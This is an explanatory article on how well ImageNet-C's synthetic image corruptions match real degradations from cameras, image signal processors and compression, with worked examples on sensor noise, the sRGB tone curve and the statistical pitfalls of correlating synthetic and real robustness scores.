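# How well synthetic image corruptions match real camera, sensor and compression degradations

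## How do real photographs get degraded, and how do benchmarks imitate it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Researchers usually test classifiers on clear, well-exposed photographs, and the share a classifier labels correctly is its clean accuracy. Cameras in cars, phones and warehouses often produce pictures that are grainy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed, and a classifier with high clean accuracy can fail on them. Collecting and labelling enough photographs with each kind of damage takes a lot of work, so most research on the problem starts with good photographs that already have labels and uses a program to degrade them.

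Synthetic corruption is damage that a program adds to a finished digital image, while real degradation arises when someone takes, processes or sends a picture in actual use. The standard benchmark for synthetic corruption is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created it by corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways. They described these corruptions as "frequently encountered in natural images". Whether a classifier that withstands synthetic corruption also withstands real degradation depends first on how real degradation arises.

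### From the scene to the raw image

Suppose somebody photographs a cyclist with a phone on a misty evening. Before the cyclist's light reaches the phone, droplets in the air scatter some of it out of its path and scatter other light in. This effect grows with distance, so the houses at the end of the street fade more than the bicycle does.

Light then passes through the lens, which may carry fingerprints, drops or ice. The lens focuses exactly at only one distance, and the range around it that still looks sharp shrinks as the aperture, the opening that admits light, widens. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mobile Computational Photography* that phones, with their small fixed apertures, produce little out-of-focus blur, and that most phones now offer to add it in software. Some of the background blur in real photographs is therefore itself simulated. The lens also delivers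 less light to the corners of the sensor than to the middle.

A longer exposure lets the sensor collect more light, but a moving cyclist travels further in that time and leaves a streak. Optical stabilisers counteract much of the hand's shake but can't correct for the cyclist's movement. If the exposure is too long, pixels in the brightest areas, such as a street lamp, reach the most charge they can hold, and the detail there is permanently lost. To control brightness, a phone with a fixed aperture can adjust only the exposure time and the gain, the factor by which the camera multiplies the recorded signal.

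A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes that turn photons into electrical charge. Because light arrives in discrete photons, two pixels facing the same grey wall collect slightly different numbers of them, which is called shot noise. The electronics add their own fluctuations, called read noise. Both affect phones more than larger cameras, since a typical phone sensor measures about 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 for a full-frame one. According to Delbracio and colleagues, a phone's small aperture collects two orders of magnitude less light than that of a typical single-lens reflex camera. Phones compensate with gain, which amplifies the noise along with the signal.

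Each photodiode sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so it records only one colour. The filters are usually arranged in a mosaic called the Bayer pattern. The resulting raw image has one number per pixel, roughly proportional to the light received. The raw image of the cyclist already contains mist, a streak, some clipped highlights and a lot of grain.

### What the camera does to the damage

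Inside the phone, an image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a viewable picture within milliseconds. Makers order its steps somewhat differently, and many of the algorithms are proprietary. In the sequence that Delbracio and colleagues describe, the ISP first subtracts the small value that the sensor records even in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, and multiplies the pixel values in the dim corners to even out the brightness. This multiplication also amplifies the noise in the corners.

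The next step is demosaicing, in which the ISP estimates the two colour values missing at each pixel from the surrounding pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are therefore interpolated. If noise makes one reading too high, the estimates around it also rise, so grain that was independent from pixel to pixel turns into small coloured blotches.

White balance divides each colour channel by an estimate of the illumination's colour, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. The blue channel is weak under such a lamp, so it is divided by a small number, which amplifies its noise more than that of the other two channels. A wrong estimate tints the whole picture. The camera then converts the colours from the sensor's colour space to a standard one and adjusts them to the maker's taste. Some makers give the same camera different colour settings in different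 parts of the world.

Denoising smooths out the remaining grain, but it can also remove texture that resembles grain. Too little leaves visible noise, but too much wipes out the weave of the cyclist's jacket, so noise in the capture can become blur in the final photograph. The stage at which denoising happens varies by design. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes it as an operation on the raw data, while Delbracio and colleagues show it after the colour adjustments and add that some ISPs do it before, or both before and after.

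The tone curve then squeezes the sensor's 1,024 or more brightness levels into the 256 of an ordinary picture file, and a further curve encodes them in sRGB, the standard colour encoding of finished pictures. Values in sRGB are no longer proportional to light, because the encoding stretches the shadows and compresses the highlights. This amplifies noise in dark areas relative to bright ones. If readings scatter between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of full brightness in a dark patch, and between 79.5 and 80.5 per cent in a bright one, the sRGB curve alone spreads the dark readings over about 17 of the 256 levels and the bright readings over little more than one. Sharpening, which boosts fine detail, then makes any surviving grain crisper.

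Not all of these steps destroy information. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses a simulated pipeline in which tone mapping and colour correction are reversible, so denoising and demosaicing are the main sources of distortion. JPEG compression at quality 90, a mild setting, further lowered the performance of the paper's method. A real camera that clips highlights and rounds to 256 levels cannot reverse its tone curve exactly, so the simulation probably understates the distortion from tone mapping and colour correction.

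Most phones complicate this by taking several frames for each press of the button. Averaging frames of equal exposure divides the noise by the square root of their number, so four frames halve it if nothing moves. HDR+, which Google built into its Nexus and Pixel phones, merges two to eight deliberately underexposed raw frames. It compares small tiles of each frame with a reference frame and relies mostly on the reference where they differ by more than noise would explain. The wall behind the moving cyclist is therefore averaged from all the frames, but the cyclist from only a few, so the noise varies across the picture. Alignment errors add ghosts and jagged edges around moving things.

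Finally, the camera resizes the image, compresses it, usually as a JPEG, and saves it. Sharing the image may resize and compress it again, and a faulty memory chip or cable can corrupt it. By then, the damage from the mist, lens and sensor has passed through about ten further operations.

### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to finished photographs. The corruptions fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the corruptions also vary at random between images, so that each image gets a different pattern of fog, for example.

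Each corruption is a short function, and the functions imitate real degradation in rather different ways. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the released code, with motion blur rewritten and the other functions using operations close to the original.

Some of the corruption functions roughly follow a physical process. The shot noise function treats each colour value as a photon count and draws a random count around it. A fully white pixel stands for 60 photons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a small disk, which is roughly what an unfocused lens does to a point of light. Zoom blur averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself, as if the camera had moved quickly forward. The JPEG function runs a real JPEG encoder, but at quality settings from 25 down to 7, far below the 90 of the simulated camera described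 above.

The weather functions mostly lay something over the picture. The frost function blends the image with a random crop from a photograph of frost, giving the frost a weight of 0.4 at severity 1 and 0.75 at severity 5. The code lists six frost photographs but, apparently by mistake, only draws from the first five. Fog adds a cloud-like random pattern that does not depend on how far away objects are. Snow begins as random specks, which the program enlarges, thins out, smears into streaks and adds to a whitened version of the picture.

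Two of the 15 corruptions, glass blur and elastic transformation, have hardly any counterpart in real photographs. Glass blur smooths the picture, swaps pixels at random with neighbours up to a few pixels away, and smooths it again. Hendrycks and Dietterich relate it to frosted windows and panels, but few people take photographs through these. Elastic transformation shifts and stretches regions of the picture, and it is the only corruption for which they name no cause. The nearest natural effect is perhaps the shimmer over a hot road.

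The brightness corruption in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark only adds light, and no other corruption covers photographs that are simply too dark. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe contrast as something that can be high or low, but the code only lowers it, to 40 per cent of the original at severity 1 and 5 per cent at severity 5.

### Where the damage enters

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort degradations by where they arise: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image signal processor (including rendering and compression), or the system that transfers the data. They classify the visible effect separately, such as noise, blur or a colour shift, because the same effect can have different origins. Defocus, camera movement and excessive denoising all produce blur, but only defocus blur depends on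 distance from the camera, and only blur from camera movement depends on exposure time. They use "causal" to mean where in the imaging pipeline a degradation originates, and they assign ambiguous cases by convention.

Applied to ImageNet-C, the scheme gives the following picture. The middle column describes the operations at the image size of ImageNet-C.

| Corruption | What the program does to the finished picture | Origin of the damage it imitates, after Becker and colleagues |
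|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds a random amount to every colour value | sensor and optics |
| Shot noise | redraws every value as a simulated photon count | sensor and optics |
| Impulse noise | sets 3 to 27 per cent of values to the minimum or maximum | sensor and optics |
| Defocus blur | averages over a disk of 3 to 10 pixels' radius | sensor and optics |
| Glass blur | smooths, shuffles neighbouring pixels, smooths again | sensor and optics |
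| Motion blur | smears the picture in one direction | sensor and optics |
| Zoom blur | averages with copies up to 10 to 30 per cent larger | sensor and optics |
| Snow | adds streaked specks and whitens | environment |
| Frost | blends in a photograph of frost | environment |
| Fog | adds a cloud-like pattern | environment |
| Brightness | adds a fixed amount to each pixel's brightness | ISP and compression |
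| Contrast | pulls all values toward the mean | ISP and compression |
| Elastic transformation | shifts and stretches regions | ISP and compression |
| Pixelation | shrinks to 60 to 25 per cent of the width, then enlarges | ISP and compression |
| JPEG compression | encodes at quality 25 to 7 | ISP and compression |

Seven of the 15 corruptions imitate damage from the lens or sensor, three from the environment and five from later processing. None imitates a transfer fault. Some placements are debatable. Hendrycks and Dietterich put brightness in the weather family because daylight varies, but Becker and colleagues group it with exposure and gamma, which the camera controls.

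The program applies every corruption to a finished sRGB picture that a camera has already demosaiced, denoised, sharpened and compressed. Ten of the 15 corruptions imitate damage that happens earlier, so the program applies them too late. In a real out-of-focus photograph, the lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, so the camera's software receives a soft picture with sharp grain. Synthetic defocus blurs the scene and the grain together. The program also adds synthetic noise after the camera has denoised the picture and applied its tone curve, so the denoiser doesn't reduce that noise and the tone curve doesn't compress it in the highlights.

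ImageNet-C adds its corruptions after an image has been shrunk, whereas a real photograph is usually degraded before. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a Python version of the benchmark's code, takes images that are already 224 by 224 pixels. A phone picture may be 4,000 pixels wide, so shrinking it to 224 merges about 18 by 18 original pixels into each new one. If the software averages them, most fine grain vanishes, while the benchmark's noise stays at full strength. To match severity 5 noise after shrinking, a real photograph would need grain so heavy at its original size that its owner probably wouldn't keep it. A blur disk with a radius of 10 pixels in the small image corresponds to one of nearly 180 pixels in the original.

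Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C's corrupted images as "lightly compressed JPEGs", so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. In real photographs, too, noise comes before compression, so this accidentally makes the benchmark slightly more realistic. But it also makes the label "Gaussian noise" inexact. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reported that the saved files were significantly harder for classifiers than the same corruptions applied in memory and never saved. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore scores the "in memory" and "on disk" versions as separate corruptions. Because of this difference, two laboratories can both report results on ImageNet-C's corruptions without having tested the same pictures. TensorFlow also offers its own version, and a later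 release fixed the order of cropping and resizing and the encoding of the files.

### Severity and score

Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Becker and colleagues applied the corruptions to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs for testing object detectors, and measured how far each result departed from the original. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic comparison of pixel values in which a lower figure means greater damage. At severity 1, JPEG compression scored 28.1 decibels and fog 13.9. By this measure, elastic transformation did more damage at severity 2 (12.8 decibels) than at severity 5 (18.2). Pixel differences are a crude guide to how difficult an image is for a detector, since brightening a whole picture changes every pixel and may hide nothing. Becker and colleagues present their figures as measures of corruption strength,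 not as predictions of when detectors will fail.

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their corruptions differed in difficulty and corrected for it in the scoring. For a classifier *f*, a corruption *c* and a severity *s*, let *E* be the error rate, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong. The corruption error divides the classifier's errors, added up over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the baseline:

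$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7. Its corruption error was 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur, so it improved a great deal on AlexNet for brightness but only a little for glass blur.

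An accurate classifier gets a low mCE partly because it makes few mistakes on any picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score, the relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that the damage adds to those on clean images:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

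On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, although its error on clean images was 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two generations of networks. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods before testing.

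In their formal definition, corruption robustness is a classifier's expected accuracy over corruptions weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. The mCE instead gives every corruption the same weight, which makes it a weaker guide to performance on real photographs. Bit errors count as much as JPEG compression, and the three kinds of noise make up a fifth of the score, even though a camera that merges frames and denoises them may never produce a picture with noise like that.

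## What would make a simulated degradation faithful?

ImageNet-C's noise looks unlike a phone's, and whether that matters depends on what the simulation is for. An engineer designing a denoiser wants statistical fidelity, meaning that the simulated noise has the same measurable properties as the sensor's. A warehouse operator training a classifier wants training value, meaning that training on simulated degradations raises accuracy on the warehouse camera's real pictures. A buyer choosing among classifiers wants predictive fidelity, meaning that the classifiers' results on simulated degradations predict their results on real ones. Each of these needs its own test, and a simulation can pass one and fail another.

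### Comparing the images

To isolate real noise, a researcher can photograph a still scene many times and average the frames into a nearly clean reference. Subtracting the reference from a single frame leaves the noise, and a histogram records how often each error value occurs. If real noise takes the value *i* with probability *p* and simulated noise takes it with probability *q*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two histograms is

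$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histograms of real and simulated noise is zero when the two are identical. If real errors of −1, 0 and +1 occur 25, 50 and 25 per cent of the time, and the simulation produces them 20, 60 and 20 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. It becomes infinite if real noise contains a value that the simulation never produces. But a histogram doesn't record where in the image the errors fall. Shuffling the real noise at random across the image would leave the divergence at zero, even though it would turn the coloured blotches left by demosaicing into independent grain.

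Other measures compare features, the numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) takes features from Inception, an image classifier, for a set of real and a set of simulated images. It summarises each set by the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of its features and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

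where *r* stands for real and *s* for simulated, and lower is closer. FID ignores which simulated image belongs to which real one. A simulator that overexposed the pictures it should have darkened, and darkened the others, could still score well, because the set as a whole would contain the right mixture.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two versions of the same picture. It measures how far their features differ at each position and weights the differences to agree with people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. The need for pairs is a serious limit, because a photograph taken in fog rarely has a fog-free version. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measurements of corruption strength, which include LPIPS, cannot be applied directly to naturally degraded photographs. Recapture avoids the problem by using a camera to photograph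 a displayed picture again under chosen settings.

*ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) compared simulated changes of lighting and camera settings with real recaptures and reported close matches on FID and LPIPS. It also measured the distance between Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of feature channels responds together and so capture texture and overall style but not position in the image. Finally, it compared the centroid, or average position, of each group of images in feature space. For one ImageNet class, the real recaptures lay 13 to 18 units from ImageNet-C's corruptions and only 3 to 5 from the simulated recaptures. Part of that gap arises because ImageNet-C includes fog and glass blur, which no camera setting produces.

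These measures can give different results for how strong a corruption is. At severity 1, fog lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) far more than JPEG compression did, but Becker and colleagues found the two nearly equal on LPIPS, at 0.206 and 0.215.

### Quality for people and quality for machines

LPIPS imitates human judgement, but people and classifiers often disagree about which damage is serious. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, degraded 10,000 photographs in 250 ways each and ran 75 vision models on the results, including models that classify images, detect objects and outline objects. They scored each damaged image by how often the models kept their original answers and how often they answered correctly. They then tested whether seven measures of image quality for human viewers could predict this score.

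In classification, the rank correlations (1 means the same ordering, 0 means no relation) ranged from 0.24 for PSNR to 0.39 for DISTS, a relative of LPIPS. LPIPS reached 0.32. Disagreement among the models can't explain such low figures, because when Wang and colleagues randomly split the models into two groups, the two groups' classification scores for the images had a rank correlation of 0.91. A predictor they trained on machine scores reached 0.70.

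One reason is that damage to the main object lowered the machine score much faster than damage to the background, while PSNR averages over all pixels. Another may be that some photographs are hard to classify even when undamaged, and comparing a damaged image with its original doesn't measure that. All the damage in this study was synthetic, so the study shows that human and machine quality differ, but not how either changes on real photographs.

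### Training on the simulation

To measure training value, a researcher trains a model on simulated damage and tests it on real damage. The researcher must also compare it with a model trained without simulated images, to see whether they helped, and with one trained on the same number of real degraded images instead, to see how much of the possible gain they achieved. Kim and colleagues made both comparisons when they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 800 pictures, replacing half with either real or simulated recaptures. Accuracy on recaptures made under camera settings absent from training rose by 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points with the real ones and by 4.1 to 5.1 with the simulated ones, depending on how else they altered the training images.

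A simulation can be useful for training even if it doesn't resemble the damage in the test. Kim and colleagues also report benefits on ImageNet-C, although their simulated images imitate lighting and camera settings, not fog or JPEG blocks. Varied training images may discourage a network from relying on fragile details. Conversely, a perfect simulation of mild grain would have almost no training value for a classifier that already handles it.

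### When a high correlation means nothing

To measure predictive fidelity, a researcher takes several models, scores each on simulated damage (*s*) and on real damage (*t*), and computes the Pearson correlation across the models:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Nothing in this formula refers to what the images look like, so a picture that looks wrong to people may still rank models correctly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, and found a correlation of 0.87 between synthetic and real snow although the two look different to a human observer, but only 0.35 for fog. They correlated raw scores, however, and raw scores can agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the damage.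 Five imaginary classifiers show how (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Model | Clean accuracy | Synthetic damage | Real damage | Synthetic drop | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 74 | 52 | 40 | 22 | 34 |
| C | 78 | 60 | 44 | 18 | 34 |
| D | 82 | 61 | 46 | 21 | 36 |
| E | 86 | 67 | 50 | 19 | 36 |

The synthetic and real scores correlate at about 0.97 because both rise with clean accuracy, at correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. The drops from clean accuracy correlate at exactly 0. Model B loses the most on synthetic damage and, tied with C, the least on real damage. A buyer could have ranked the five models just as well from clean accuracy alone, so the high correlation between scores does not show that synthetic damage predicts real damage.

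Many real classifiers behave like the imaginary ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test images with its accuracy on altered or newly collected ones. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts nearly three times as much as one from 50 to 55. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, clean accuracy explained 99.0 per cent of the variation in accuracy under synthetic fog and 99.7 per cent of the variation on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

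Given these two figures, accuracy under synthetic fog must correlate at 0.98 or more with accuracy on the fresh photographs in any group of models that fits both trends this closely. Nobody had added fog to the fresh photographs, so this correlation couldn't be evidence that the synthetic fog was realistic.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines appear. Picture two categories as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The damage shrinks the distance between their centres by a factor *α*, widens the clouds by a factor *γ*, and may also push them in a random direction. Any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of the damage then falls close to the line

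$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{damaged}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

where *Φ*⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The damage sets the slope, and clean accuracy does the rest.

Some corruptions don't follow this pattern. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, clean accuracy explained 44 per cent of the variation in models' accuracy on the noisy images. With noise of similar strength that matched the correlations between pixels in the photographs, it explained 93 per cent. The two kinds of noise would have nearly identical histograms, so a simulation could have a tiny KL divergence from the real noise and still mispredict which models cope with it.

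When imaging conditions really change, a model's accuracy on familiar images can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ones. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on microscope images of tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent on images from a new hospital, which differed mainly in staining and imaging methods. A simulation that predicted those scores would be valuable.

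### Taking clean accuracy out

The simplest remedy is to correlate the models' drops in accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, did this for 21 models and warned that the comparison is fair only if the models have similar clean accuracies. They say theirs do, although they range from ResNet-18, which usually scores about 70 per cent on ImageNet, to large networks that score above 80. Still, clean accuracy doesn't seem to have driven their results. Drops under similar corruptions correlated at 0.67 on average and drops under different kinds at only 0.10, whereas differences in clean accuracy would have raised both correlations.

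Drops remove the influence of clean accuracy completely only if each extra point of it brings one extra point under damage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives the example of one model that falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another that falls from 90 to 76. If accurate models generally lose more, on both synthetic and real damage, their drops will correlate through clean accuracy all over again. The paper therefore fits a baseline *β* to ordinary models, which gives the damaged accuracy to expect at each clean accuracy, and defines a model's effective robustness as the distance above it:

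$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{damaged}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

On this measure, robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so this figure is relevant to the statistical trap rather than to camera damage.

If one fits a straight line to each set of scores in the imaginary example, the distances from the lines correlate at 0.26, which isn't much better than the 0 for the drops. Five models are too few to settle the matter, because a measured correlation of 0 between the drops is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.88 to 0.88. The example therefore gives no evidence that the simulation predicts anything beyond clean accuracy, but it doesn't rule that out.

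A training method can raise effective robustness while making the model worse overall. In one test on video frames in the same paper, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but ResNet-50 models trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the hard frames than the ordinary version. Any report of effective robustness should therefore also give raw accuracy.

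The baseline also depends on the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses several clean test sets as the control instead of one, which makes the apparent advantage of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, disappear. Researchers also can't assume that the line slopes upwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) argues that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features in the images, can make more accurate models do worse on shifted data.

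### Ranks, severities and families

A buyer cares about how the models rank, so it helps to report which models change rank between the synthetic and real tests. The ranking can also depend on severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths and found that the ranking changed with strength, which an average over all strengths hides. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3 because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for their task. Their correlations might have differed at another severity.

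Before comparing rankings, researchers should match the strength of the synthetic damage to that of the real damage. In the imaginary example, the synthetic damage lowers accuracy by 20 points on average and the real damage by 35, so a stronger synthetic setting would be fairer. The same severity number can mean different strengths in two software packages, even for the same kind of damage, so Becker and colleagues propose comparing measured distortion instead. If the real photograph has no matching clean version, a researcher can choose the setting at which a reference model loses as much accuracy as it does on real photographs. But this fits the simulation to the real drop, so the match can't count as a successful forecast.

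A large number of models can also mislead. Miller and colleagues found that changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the same line. Testing fifty ResNets of various depths and training lengths therefore shows little more about how differently built models react than testing a handful would. It is better to count independent families of models and to include some trained with robustness methods, since those are more likely to fall off the line.

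None of these remedies turns a correlation into an estimate of the real drop. Adding a constant to every score on one side, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. If real damage lowered each imaginary model's accuracy on real pictures by another 20 points, the correlation would still be 0.97, but model E would get 30 per cent right instead of 50, while its synthetic score stayed at 67.

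Anyone deciding whether E is good enough for a warehouse needs to know how far its real accuracy falls below its synthetic accuracy. The gap averages 15 points in the table. A fitted line can correct for it. For these five models, real accuracy is roughly 0.8 times synthetic accuracy minus 3.6 points. But fitting the line requires labelled photographs with real damage, and the line may fail if the real damage gets stronger or weaker.

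## How does simulated noise differ from camera noise?

Noise is probably the best documented of the degradations that ImageNet-C simulates. Its physics is well understood, and a camera on a tripod can photograph the same still scene with heavy noise and with almost none, which is hardly possible with fog. Engineers who build denoisers have used such pairs to check how closely simulated noise resembles real noise and how useful it is for training. They have paid much less attention to whether a classifier reacts to simulated and real noise in the same way.

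### Noise in the raw image

Suppose a pixel collects *I* photons on average under steady light. The count varies from one exposure to the next with a variance of *I*, so a pixel that averages 100 photons is typically off by 10, and one that averages 10,000 is typically off by 100. The camera multiplies the count by a gain *s*. The average reading is then *y = sI*, and its variance is *s²I*, which equals *sy*. Read noise adds a variance *r²* that doesn't depend on the light:

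$$\sigma^2(y) = s\,y + r^2$$

Here *y* runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the brightest value the sensor can record). The ISO setting controls the gain, and raising it increases both *s* and *r*.

Anyone with the camera can measure *s* and *r*. In *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2021) photographed an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels and plotted the variance of the readings against their mean, which gives a line with slope *s*. Frames taken in complete darkness contain no shot noise, so their variance gives *r²*.

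Real sensors deviate from this formula in several ways. The electronics read the sensor out row by row, and a small fluctuation while reading one row shifts the whole row. Zou and Fu (2022), in *Estimating Fine-Grained Noise Model via Contrastive Learning*, model this row noise as one random offset per row. Even a tiny offset can be visible. If each pixel has independent noise of 0.005 and each row an offset of 0.001, then averaging 1,000 pixels along a row reduces the independent noise to 0.00016 but leaves the offset unchanged, so the picture shows faint horizontal bands. Zou and Fu also include a colour bias, a constant shift in each colour channel that becomes obvious in very dark pictures. Other errors appear at the same sensor positions in every photograph.

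Read noise can also have long tails, meaning extreme readings occur more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. *Progressive Joint Low-light Enhancement and Noise Removal for Raw Images* (Lu and Jung, 2021) lists two models for such noise, a mixture of Poisson distributions and the Tukey lambda distribution, which has a parameter for the weight of its tails. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the Tukey lambda distribution to phone sensors, the parameter came out close to 0.14, the value at which the distribution is nearly Gaussian. Long tails therefore seem to matter little for the phones they measured.

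Finally, the camera rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels. A 10-bit sensor has 1,024 levels, and rounding adds an error of about 0.0003, which is negligible in a normally exposed picture. If software later brightens a very dark picture a hundredfold, the error grows to 0.03 and is easy to see.

### Noise in ImageNet-C

The copy of the released code in YAMLE contains three short noise functions. With *x* for a colour value between 0 and 1 and *c* for the strength, they compute the following, and each clips its result to the range from 0 to 1:

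- Gaussian noise: *x* plus a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation *c*
- Shot noise: a Poisson draw with mean *cx*, divided by *c*
- Impulse noise: either 0 or 1 with probability *c*, and otherwise *x*

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot: photons in a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
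| Impulse: share of values replaced | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

All three functions apply noise to each colour value in the finished image separately. The errors in a pixel's red, green and blue values are unrelated to each other and to the errors in neighbouring pixels, and they don't depend on the pixel's row or position on the sensor.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that Gaussian noise "can appear in low-lighting conditions". Their simulated noise is equally strong in shadows and highlights, as if a camera had read noise and no shot noise. At severity 5 it is so strong that clipping turns about 19 per cent of the values in a mid-grey area completely black or white. In a dark area with value 0.05, clipping removes most of the downward errors and keeps the upward ones, so the area's average brightness rises to about 0.18.

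The shot noise function correctly makes variance grow in proportion to the value, but it has to simulate extremely few photons to produce visible damage. At severity 5, a colour value can only come out as 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so the picture has at most 64 colours, and about one in twenty values at full brightness drops to 0. In a raw image with *s* = 0.002, full brightness corresponds to 500 photons, and shot noise there is only 4.5 per cent of the signal.

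Impulse noise has the weakest connection to sensors. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that bit errors can cause it. Because the function replaces colour values independently, the share of pixels with at least one wrong value is larger than the figures in the table, about 9 per cent at severity 1 and 61 per cent at severity 5. A defective photodiode, by contrast, would cause an error in the same place in every picture, and demosaicing would spread it into a small coloured smudge if the ISP failed to correct it.

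### What the tone curve does to noise

A camera adds noise to the raw image, but a classifier receives the finished picture. The two differ partly because of the curve that encodes brightness in sRGB. Cheng, Xie and Chen (2022), in *Optimizing Image Compression via Joint Learning with Denoising*, give it as

$$\Gamma(y) = \begin{cases} 12.92\,y & y \le 0.0031308 \\ 1.055\,y^{1/2.4} - 0.055 & y > 0.0031308 \end{cases}$$

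A small error in *y* becomes an error of about that size times the slope of the curve. Above the threshold, the slope is

$$\Gamma'(y) \approx 0.44\,y^{-0.583}$$

which is steep for dark values and shallow for bright ones.

Suppose a camera with *s* = 0.002 and *r* = 0.005 photographs two grey patches, one at 5 per cent of full brightness and one at 50 per cent. The raw noise variance is 0.002 × 0.05 + 0.005² = 0.000125 for the dark patch and 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.005² = 0.001025 for the bright one, so the standard deviations are about 0.011 and 0.032. Converting to sRGB multiplies each by the slope of the sRGB curve, which is 2.52 at the dark patch and 0.66 at the bright one. The results are about 0.028 and 0.021, so the dark patch is noisier in the sRGB image, although it was less noisy in the raw data.

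| | Dark patch | Bright patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Raw noise | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Value in sRGB | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Noise after the sRGB curve | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-C shot noise, severity 1 | 0.064 | 0.111 |

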